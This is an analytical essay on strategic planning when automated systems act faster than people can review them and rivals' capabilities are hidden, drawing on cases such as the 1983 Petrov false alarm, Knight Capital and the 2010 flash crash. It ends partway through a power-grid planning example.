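# Strategic Planning When Machines Decide Faster Than People and Rivals' Capabilities Are Hidden

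## What a strategic plan assumes about time and about an adversary

Strategic planning means deciding in advance how a government, an armed force or a company will pursue its aims while others pursue theirs. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), by the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith, defines strategy as a calculation of how means relate to political ends "under conditions of interaction and uncertainty". Interaction means that the adversary also makes choices and changes them in response. Uncertainty means that planners must commit money and forces before they have all the facts.

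Strategic planners usually assume that they will see trouble coming, that they will have time to decide how to respond, and that they know roughly what an adversary can do. Automation weakens the first two assumptions. When software acts at machine speed, too fast for a person to review each action before it takes effect, a crisis may be over before anyone with authority has heard of it. Secrecy weakens the third assumption, because an adversary may have hidden capabilities, meaning ones that planners can neither confirm nor rule out before a decision is due.

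Neither difficulty is new. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries have automated many parts of their nuclear weapons infrastructure since the 1960s. Automation now reaches further into ordinary headquarters work. In August 2026 NATO announced that its Maven Smart System, which its commands use to follow a developing situation and speed up decisions, had reached full operational capability.

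### Forecasts, contingency plans and warning

A strategic forecast is a judgement about how a situation will develop over months or years, such as whether a rival will build a certain weapon or move against a neighbour. It helps only if the event arrives slowly enough for someone to act on the forecast, and only if the forecaster understands the other side. In September 1962 US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba. Davis (2003), a scholar of intelligence analysis at the CIA, counts this among the cases where analysts expected events to follow the usual pattern and they did not. The analysts did not know, among other things, how badly the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had misread the seriousness of American warnings.

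A contingency plan is a response prepared in advance for an event that may or may not happen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, the US military's doctrine on the subject, distinguishes contingency planning from crisis planning mainly by who sets the timetable. Staffs write contingency plans in quiet periods, on their own schedule. In a crisis they follow the same process, but outside events set the deadline. Contingency planning gets the thinking done early, but carrying out the plan still takes time. The doctrine directs planners to work out how long an operation needs, from the first decision to commit forces through mobilisation and deployment, and to know the capabilities and limitations of the enemy's weapons and tactics. A plan that needs six weeks of mobilisation is of little use when only two are available, and a plan built around the wrong enemy weapon may be useless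 however quickly it is carried out.

Strategic warning is notice of a threat early enough to change plans or forces, not only to react. Davis contrasts it with tactical warning, the attempt to find out when, where and how a particular attack will come. Strategic warning covers broader changes, such as an attack becoming more likely or the adversary finding a new means of doing harm. Davis compares a government to a homeowner, who can buy lights, locks and an alarm without knowing when, or whether, a burglar will come. He accepts that some surprise is inevitable and would judge warning by how much damage it prevents rather than how well it predicts.

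Reading the public record on the attacks of 11 September 2001, Davis finds that intelligence officers gave strategic warning and policymakers believed it, yet the government did not take protective measures to match. Because warning alone does not produce a response, National Intelligence University (2024) treats the two as a single process. Grabo (2002) goes further in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook drawn from decades of work as a US warning analyst, and writes that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker". Grabo recalls a discussion among people from several intelligence agencies in which one reminded the others that analysts using the warning method had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because no one believed them. A warning must therefore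 come early enough to leave time for persuading policymakers as well as for responding, and faster computers do not obviously shorten the time persuasion takes.

### What an adversary can do and what it means to do

Warning analysts distinguish what an adversary could do with its forces and tools (capability) from what its leaders have decided or would decide to do (intention). The Cuban estimate was wrong about intention. According to the editor's preface to Grabo's book, it was hard during the Cold War to find out how many tanks, aircraft and ships the Warsaw Pact had, but somewhat harder to learn what Communist leaders were thinking. Spies and satellite photographs could supply part of the count.

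This gave planners a reason to base their plans on an adversary's capabilities rather than its intentions. A leader can change intentions overnight, but an armoured division takes years to raise and is hard to hide. The reasoning depends on capabilities being large, slow to build and visible. It works poorly for attack software, which satellites can't photograph and its owner can alter in an afternoon. A planner facing an adversary with such software has to estimate both capability and intention, with less evidence for either.

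### Two kinds of speed

"Speed" covers two problems in this field. One is that some events unfold in milliseconds to minutes. Missile defence works at this pace, and so did the automated trading in the 2010 US stock market crash. People have little time to think during such events, so they have to do most of their thinking beforehand.

The other is the speed at which capabilities change. A rival may gain a new ability within months, while armed forces and institutions take years to adjust. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan-Riekhof and Lin, 2026) argues that once a new technology is in use, it may be too late to shape its applications or prepare for the consequences, so early warning of new capabilities is increasingly essential.

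Institutions can be slow to adapt, as an older case from the air war over Vietnam shows. According to *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025), the American AIM-7 Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12 percent of the time, and rigid tactics slowed pilots down. The US Navy responded with its Top Gun training programme in 1969. The US Air Force had fought in the same skies but didn't set up its equivalent, the Red Flag exercises, until 1975, after the war. In those six years, a rival updating its software every six months would have released twelve new versions.

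Planners can prepare for fast events if they know what kind of event to expect. When capabilities change quickly, planners lose that knowledge. Planning is hardest when an adversary uses an unfamiliar tool too quickly for anyone to study it.

### Decisions with no single decider

In a traditional chain of command, an officer decides and others carry out the order, so anyone who wants to stop the action knows whom to call. In many automated systems, by contrast, a large number of programs, often belonging to different organisations, each follow a narrow rule and react to what the others have just done. The overall result may be something that none of the owners chose, and no single person can call it off because each controls only a part.

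Raska describes military decision-making as moving in this direction, with arrangements that are no longer linear or centrally controlled. He gives the example of Ukraine's forces, which have used modified commercial drones that locate enemy positions on their own, even without satellite navigation. One drone reporting a position is simple enough, but the difficulty grows as more systems use each other's output as input. Raska warns of a "digital fog of war" in which several AI systems of uneven reliability reinterpret nearly every event.

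The sociologist Charles Perrow gave an account of why such arrangements are hard to manage, and *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) applies it to military AI. Perrow sorted organisations by how complex they are and by how tightly their parts are coupled, meaning how quickly trouble in one part passes to the next. In a loosely coupled organisation such as a university, a mistake in one department leaves time to recover. Complex systems need people on the spot who can deal with unforeseen problems, while tightly coupled systems need a centre that can act at once for the whole. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both, and Perrow doubted that delegating decisions to lower levels would help, because people there cannot foresee failures elsewhere in the system.

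Johnson counts AI algorithms as tightly coupled, which seems too general because coupling depends on how people connect a system to others. A model is loosely coupled if an officer has to read its recommendation before anything happens, but the same model is tightly coupled if it is wired directly to a weapon.

### Boyd's cycle

The most common description of decision-making under time pressure comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew F-86 fighters in Korea. From the 1970s onward, he developed a model that divides a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a manoeuvre and carries it out. This changes the situation, so the pilot observes again. Soldiers and businesspeople call this cycle the OODA loop. A pilot who completes it faster than an opponent has an advantage, because the opponent is always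 responding to a situation that has already passed.

Many popular versions stop there and treat the loop as an argument for speed. Boyd came to put more weight on orientation, the step at which people interpret what they see through experience, culture, training and new information. Orientation, Boyd wrote, "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". If people misinterpret what they see, a faster cycle only leads them to the wrong action sooner. An attacker can therefore win by confusing an opponent as well as by outpacing it, which is how Raska reads Boyd's later work.

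Critics whom Johnson cites find the loop too simple and too focused on speed. They accept that it is useful in air combat but see little use for it in managing a nuclear confrontation, a civil war or an insurgency, and they object that no evidence could prove it false. Defenders answer that Boyd intended it as an analogy, not a tested model. That defence is fair, but it concedes a lot, because a planner cannot use an analogy to work out how many seconds are worth giving up for a better picture of the situation.

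Johnson and Raska both worry that automation will displace orientation in particular. Machines are good at gathering data and executing orders quickly, but systems that learn from past examples have little to learn from when examples are scarce, as they are for nuclear attacks. Johnson wrote in 2022 that machines could not reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation. Smith, writing in December 2026, leaves open whether AI can only assist strategic judgement or might eventually exercise it.

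### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a situation in which no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still happen under this definition. But, as Horowitz explains, it should happen only when a government deliberately chooses it to defend a core interest, and never because leaders fear what will happen if they wait. The danger is a preemptive attack, one that a side makes because it believes the other is about to strike. (A preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, has a different motive.)

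Much depends on whether a government trusts its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. A government that does can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, while one that doesn't has to consider firing before its weapons are lost. Horowitz expects states with these doubts to be more likely to put AI into their nuclear forces in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. He also says that the evidence is too thin to test this claim, and that fear of accidents might instead make states more careful. Even untested, the argument is a reason to examine how long a government believes it can safely wait.

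### The false alarm of September 1983

The standard example of a person with minutes to judge a machine's warning is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, in 1983. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet ground radars could detect incoming warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes. To extend this to about 30, the Soviet Union had recently brought into service satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow where staff checked the satellites' warnings.

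Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. Petrov described the night to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A second launch appeared a minute later, then three more. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he spent left his leaders less time to respond. Operators watching by other means reported no missiles, but the protocol gave priority to the computer readout. Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had happened, and he knew he had been right.

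He distrusted the alert because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly. Forden and colleagues report that he also believed nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Neither reason had much to do with speed. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought colleagues trained to obey orders would have passed the alarm on. In Boyd's terms, other officers would have observed the same screen and oriented differently.

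The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues suggest that it reflected off high clouds over a missile base in Montana when the sun, the base and the satellite lined up. The designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out natural background light. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different view of the same missile fields, so it took about a year to fix an error that had unfolded in minutes.

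Sources disagree about whether Petrov prevented a war. According to the BBC, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if he had confirmed the attack, and Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted. Pavel Podvig, who helped reconstruct the incident in 2000, disagrees. He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that alerts went up the chain automatically, that several command centres stood above Petrov's, and that Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. Chatham House, the London research institute, takes a middle position. It holds that Petrov's report headed off a possible preliminary command, which would have readied the system to transmit a launch order without giving one. Podvig's account is more persuasive because it rests on how the Soviet system worked, although no one can know how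 frightened leaders would have behaved that autumn. In a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters, Petrov said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

The corrected story is arguably more useful to a planner. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union had two protections: an officer willing to doubt the computer and a procedure that did not require anyone to fire on a warning alone. Horowitz worries that later systems could lose the first protection, either because a government removes the officer's post or because the officer develops automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output.

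Speed and secrecy also make each other worse, as the timetable of that night shows. Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but radars could detect the missiles only about 15 minutes before. Leaders who had to decide within ten minutes of a satellite alarm would therefore have had no radar data to check it against. Secrecy adds to what leaders need to find out in that time. Petrov dismissed the warning of five missiles because he believed a real American attack would involve far more, but he could not test that belief during the alert. If the United States had secretly found a way to cripple the Soviet command with five missiles, his screens would have looked the same and his reasoning would have misled him.

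## Working out whether people can intervene in time

A planner can check whether people will be able to control a fast-moving event by comparing two lengths of time. One is the intervention time, which is how long people need to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and stop or reverse the action. The other is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. People can intervene only if the intervention time is shorter:

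*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm*

Reactor safety specialists make the same comparison. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses human error, it considers how likely an operator is to need more time for a task than is available before undesired consequences occur. A probability is more useful here than an average, because a slow crew may be too late even if crews have ten minutes and need only eight on average.

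### A missile warning

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute what would happen if Russia launched missiles at the United States. Blair, a former US missile launch officer, assumes that the president wants to fire America's land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them in their silos.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes after Russian launch |
|---|---|---|
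| Notice | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles | 1 |
| Understand | Warning teams report how confident they are; commanders notify and brief the president | 4 to 10 |
| Decide | The president hears updates, consults and chooses | 10 to 17 |
| Act | The Pentagon sends the order, crews authenticate it, and the missiles leave their silos | 17 to 27 |
| Harm | Russian warheads begin to land | 27 to 30 |

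This leaves zero to three minutes to spare, assuming detection after one minute. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. People would then fail the test at the first stage, so speeding up the later stages would not help.

Estimates of how much of the half-hour the president would have vary. Blair allows about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) allows less than ten for taking in the information, reviewing the options and deciding. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, because confirming the attack takes up so much of the half-hour. These estimates may be closer than they look, because ground radars in Blair's timetable confirm the attack between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. A president who had to wait until the fifteenth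 would have two minutes left to take that confirmation into account.

Lewis adds that no one can cancel the American launch order once it has gone out. In a false alarm, that order is therefore the irreversible harm, and it comes around the eighteenth minute, well before the absence of explosions could reveal the mistake. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War.

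Planners can speed up the second stage by accepting more mistakes. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the rules that governed US missile warning in 2011. Short-range missiles reach forces in the field so quickly that commanders there wanted the fastest possible report, even if more reports turned out to be false. But warning of an attack on the United States itself had to be unambiguous. Under the same rules, operators could adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero.

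Faster decisions do not shorten the physical part of the last stage. A 1975 Project RAND report released by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

The deadline is partly a choice, however, because it exists to give the United States the option of launching its land-based missiles before it loses them. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch, because most US nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, which such an attack cannot reach. In Blair's timetable, submarines start to fire 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed. The usual reply is that a country would still be much worse off after losing its silos. That may be true, but it is an argument about how much the missiles are worth, and a government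 that decided it could bear the loss would have hours to find out what had happened.

### A trading failure

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software made trades that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to disused code.

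Knight's order router split large customer orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. So when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

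The first signs had come well before the harm. Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they took far longer to understand what was happening. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from, and the monitoring screen fell behind under heavy trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the firm removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set Power Peg running on those servers too.

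Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account's positions, but no automatic control enforced the limit, and the screen did not show it. By the end, the unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. If they built up at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong, but the SEC faulted the firm for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do so. If a firm lets people stop a system before they know what is wrong, they can intervene without waiting for diagnosis, which is the slowest stage. This works only where stopping is safe. A warship that switches off its defences during an attack may sink, while a broker that disconnects its router loses some business.

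Knight had also had a cheaper warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after test data got into live trading. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### A spreading cyberattack

Cyberattacks have no standard timetable, because some steps are almost instantaneous and others take long, skilled work. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists scanning a network, downloading malicious software and changing permissions as fast steps. Finding a vulnerability, working out what an unfamiliar program does and writing a patch are slow. A defender facing an attack that spreads by itself may have to do all the slow steps while the attack needs only the fast ones. Lohn puts the losses from one attack, NotPetya, in the billions of dollars.

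Lohn expects AI to do little for actions that already run at network speed, and much more for slower work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing programs and writing patches. That should shorten the time a defender needs to understand and stop an attack, although attackers look for vulnerabilities too.

Isolating a self-spreading attack sooner prevents a disproportionate number of infections, because the attack grows exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes. Defenders who take two hours to isolate the attack will face 4,096 infected machines for every one at the start, while those who take one hour will face 64, or more than 98 percent fewer.

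### How interacting systems escalate

Growth by multiplying can also arise when two automated systems respond to each other. Imagine two that exchange responses every half second, each response 10 percent larger than the one before. "Larger" could mean more shots fired, more shares sold or more computers attacked. After *n* responses,

*intensity = starting intensity × 1.1ⁿ*

The intensity doubles about every 3.6 seconds. By the time a person steps in after 30 seconds, it is roughly 300 times higher than at the start. After a minute, or 120 responses, it would be about 93,000 times higher. No real exchange could grow like that for long, because one side would run out of ammunition, money or targets, but if nothing else intervenes, only such physical limits will stop it.

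If two systems exchange 120 responses in a minute and each response is 10 percent larger than the last, the intensity ends up about 93,000 times higher. If each response is instead 10 percent smaller, the intensity halves about every 3.3 seconds, and almost nothing is left of the exchange after a minute. The size of the responses determines whether a conflict grows, and their speed determines how long people have to intervene. Slowing both systems to one response every five minutes would stretch the 120 responses over ten hours. People would then have time to intervene, but if they did not, a growing conflict would still reach the same intensity.

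One side can sometimes end the exchange alone. If one system responds with 30 percent more force than it received and the other with 30 percent less, each full round multiplies the intensity by 1.3 × 0.7, or 0.91, and the exchange dies out. But the restrained side needs to know how strongly its adversary responds, which the adversary may hide.

Real systems do not respond in fixed proportions, and suspicion may grow before violence does. *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 United Nations University essay by the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes a hypothetical AI system that puts the chance of an adversary's aggression at 70 percent and moves its own side to a defensive posture. The adversary's system treats this as preparation for an attack and reacts, which appears to confirm the first system's forecast. Each side now has apparent evidence that the other will attack, though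 neither has done so.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, examined the causes and released their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes those findings. Their account begins with a mutual fund that used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index, to protect itself against market losses.

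According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In all, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, and those who wanted to increase them bought about 50,000. Other traders had to absorb the remaining 30,000. Many of these were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold anything for long. As buyers ran short, the programs traded contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price fell by about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44.

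At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the mutual fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The original cause was still present, but everyone else now responded to it differently. In terms of the example above, the pause seems to have turned growing responses into shrinking ones. Five seconds is too short for a trading firm to hold a discussion, so the pause probably did not work by giving people time to think.

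It also covered only one product. A second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about 2:45, and according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15 percent before rebounding. Exchanges later adopted automatic halts for single stocks.

Euromoney also reported that some people in the industry did not believe the regulators' explanation, and doubted in particular that fast traders passing contracts between themselves mattered so much. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* calls those traders' algorithms the primary drivers of the crash, but says its definitive cause remains elusive. The dispute is more about how the fall began than how it ended. Prices began to recover straight after the pause, although a single case cannot rule out coincidence.

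### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks something similar could happen between armed forces. He warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018) and explained his reasoning at more length in an interview with 80,000 Hours. His argument starts from competition, which may force a military to use fast machines it distrusts because its rivals use them. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster.

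Testing offers limited protection, because however often a military tests its own systems, it cannot know how they will interact with an enemy's. If the two sides' machines start to escalate, nobody has the authority to halt both, the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for every firm at once.

Scharre presents this as a possibility that might be several decades away. Since at least the 1980s, warships and air-defence units have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too quickly for a crew to handle. Armed forces have seldom used those modes in conflict, and there have been accidents, including in 2003, when Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly forces. This experience is too limited to show how thousands of such systems would behave against each other.

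Keeping a person in the process might not help much. *Preventing a flash war* describes a hypothetical AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the land along the Polish-Lithuanian border, and proposes several responses. A commander with only minutes could not verify the report and might simply accept the machine's judgement. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes a real case using the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting on Lavender, a system Israel used to identify people as targets in Gaza. Lavender generated more than 37,000 potential targets, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each. At ten minutes each, the reviews would have taken over 6,000 hours. Officers still approved the strikes, but they had almost no time to understand each case.

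### Where the comparison with markets fails

Automation can shorten the gap between one military act and the next, but the acts themselves take as long as before. A missile still takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and an armoured division still takes days or weeks to move. The half-second exchange therefore cannot describe a war fought with intercontinental missiles. It fits better where weapons take effect almost at once, as in cyber operations, jamming, or a fight between drones that are already close together.

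A fast exchange could still set off a slower and more dangerous one. If a cyberattack happened to damage missile-warning systems, the victim might think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike, and would have only the minutes in Blair's timetable to find out whether that was true.

A government that trusts its second-strike capability also gains little from responding sooner. Automation can even help it wait. Scharre accepts that better automated sensing could give leaders more time and more reliable information.

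Machines may also reduce the size of each response. The Forge describes war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which players retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike, but the delay before it was due gave him time to cancel it, which he did with less than an hour left. The United States carried out cyberattacks instead.

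The Forge itself draws the opposite lesson, that leaders take risks with drones they would not take with pilots. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. Both effects could be real, since drones may make a first provocation more likely but a violent response less likely. People also made the decisions that escalated the 2018 exchange, and the pace was slow enough for Russia to step in.

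Lohn finds that whole cyber operations move much more slowly than the individual actions within them, even though cyber conflict looks like the best candidate for a flash war. People have to weigh what an operation is for, whom it might affect and who must agree to it. More capable machines would not necessarily remove the delay, because the people involved often want different things and have not said what they are, so someone has to find out. Lohn expects operations to remain slow as long as people want to control what is done on their behalf.

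Governments may not always insist on keeping people in these decisions. Lohn suggests that fear of a rival's delegation could speed up the decisions more than any real advance in AI, since a government that believes its adversary has handed operational choices to machines may do the same to keep pace. That belief would be hard to check, because an attack can look the same from outside whether an officer or a program approved it. Two governments could each take people out of the decision because each wrongly believed the other had already done so.

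## Finding the assumptions that fail before the plan ends

A plan usually stays in force much longer than the forecasts behind it stay accurate. Planners can't prevent this, but they can work out which assumptions are likely to fail first and decide in advance how they will detect the failure.

### How fast, distributed decisions weaken forecasts

Warning periods shrink when an attacker needs less time to prepare. Suppose an army takes six weeks to mobilise and analysts take one week to confirm what they are seeing. Leaders then have five weeks to act. If the attacker can instead prepare in four days by sending out new software, the same analysts will finish three days after the attack could have begun.

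Many outcomes also come from interactions that nobody intended. Forecasters usually ask what an adversary's leaders want and how they might get it, but this helps only when somebody wants the result. Interviewing every trading firm on the morning of the 6 May 2010 flash crash would have revealed no plan to cause one. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Langan-Riekhof and Lin consider surprises hardest to forecast when they depend on other technologies or social changes emerging too.

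People also change their behaviour in response to a forecast. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026), by a former head of US counterintelligence policy, points out that governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain. If analysts predict an attack and the defender reinforces its border, the attacker may give up, and the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. The reinforcements might also provoke the attack. When automated systems on both sides act on predictions about each other, this can all happen before an analyst has revised the forecast.

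### How long a forecast lasts

Suppose an estimate of a rival's capability starts 10 percent off and the error doubles every six months. After *n* six-month periods,

*error = starting error × 2ⁿ*

The error is 20 percent after six months, 40 percent after a year and 80 percent after 18 months, and it keeps growing. An 80 percent error on an estimate of 100 missiles means the true number could be anywhere from 20 to 180, which is little help in deciding how many interceptors to buy. If better intelligence halves the starting error to 5 percent, the error takes 24 months to reach 80 percent, only six months longer, and the improvement might need new satellites and years of recruiting spies.

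Weapons programmes need far longer. To keep the error below 80 percent for ten years, analysts would have to start with an error of less than one part in a million. Slowing the growth of the error helps much more. If the error doubled every two years instead, an estimate that started 10 percent off would take six years to reach 80 percent.

The six-month figure is only an illustration, but some measures of AI have moved at about that pace. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of software task they can complete about half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. A planner who assumed a rival's AI would stay at its current level would have been wrong by a factor of two after a little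 more than six months.

Not all errors grow this way. If each month's error is independent of the last, some of them cancel out and the total grows only with the square root of time. An error of 10 percent after six months would then be about 17 percent after 18 months and 45 percent after ten years. Other errors stop growing. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next July, but a guess based on the July average will rarely be far wrong. Physical limits also cap some errors. A rival cannot launch more submarines in five years than its shipyards can build, and planners can count the shipyards in satellite images. Planners therefore need to know how the error in each belief grows as well as how large it is today.

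### The Los Alamos argument about two clocks

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argues that defence planning has relied on a country developing its own defences about as quickly as science gives adversaries new options. While that held, a submarine's designers could make a reasonable guess about the sensors it would face decades later. Generous and colleagues expect AI to speed up science while weapons programmes keep their old pace.

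Those programmes are very slow. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. An error that doubled every six months would double 22 times in the 11 years the Navy expects to spend building the first submarine.

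To show that science can suddenly speed up, Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst about a decade ago trying to forecast progress in protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists have tested their methods in a regular competition since 1994. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 percent that year to 32 percent in 2016, or roughly 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, predictions would have become nearly as good as laboratory measurements in the 2070s, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program reached that standard in 2020.

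The paper gives two similar cases. An AI-based search found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years at researchers' previous rate of about 2,500 a year. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045.

These cases show that a straight-line forecast from past progress can be wrong by half a century. They cannot show how often that happens, because Generous and colleagues chose three fields in which AI had made a leap. A fair test would also include fields in which it had not. The leaps also differ in kind. A faster weather model is not necessarily more accurate, and a compound calculated to be stable may be useless or very hard to make.

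None of the three leaps defeated a weapon. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They add that this is not reassuring, because a country that made one would keep it secret. That is reasonable, but it makes their warning hard to disprove.

Generous and colleagues' argument about cost is stronger. They estimate that a small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea for breaking codes, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. When checking an answer costs little, many poor attempts can replace a few good ones. They also include new ways of detecting submarines in this category, which seems doubtful because somebody would still have to test the detector at sea.

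### Assumption-based planning

Military planners had trouble relying on trends long before AI. In the late 1980s, the US Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends when the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the alternative that RAND, a research institute, developed for the Army. Planners start with an existing plan, rather than a picture of the future, and look for the beliefs it depends on.

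Planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions, most of which nobody has written down. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, warns that planning itself creates new ones. For example, a company that answers a competitor by rebuilding its factory in a novel way now also depends on the new equipment arriving on time and interest rates staying stable. Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders and telling them these are all the assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add something obvious.

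Next, planners mark the assumptions that are both critical and vulnerable. An assumption is critical (Dewar calls it "load-bearing") if its failure would force the plan to change. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false before the plan ends. In Dewar's example, a dinner for two always depends on the other person being free, but that assumption is much safer for a spouse's birthday than for a first date.

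For each of these assumptions, planners choose signposts, which are observable events that would show it is failing. Dewar and colleagues write that a signpost should be unambiguous and should not be something an adversary has staged to mislead. The second condition is hard to meet when the adversary knows what the planners are watching.

Finally, planners develop shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For a driver with an unreliable car, taking it to the garage before the dinner is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging. Hedging is harder because planners have to rethink the plan as though the failure were certain. Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and working out how to respond there.

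Dewar reports that in 1987 the method showed that proposed US military doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers then added the need to maintain that lead. In late 2000 the method showed that a manufacturer's plans relied on continued economic growth, but the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

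Such stories are weak evidence, and Dewar admits that prevented surprises are hard to count. The 1993 report proposes judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful, but planners could also like a method that merely makes them feel prepared.

### An example: protecting a power grid

Suppose a ministry has a three-year plan to protect its electricity grid from a rival's cyberattacks. Utilities install a fix within 14 days of learning about a software flaw. The ministry lists three assumptions:

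| Assumption | Would its failure change the plan? | Could it fail within three years? |
|---|---|---|
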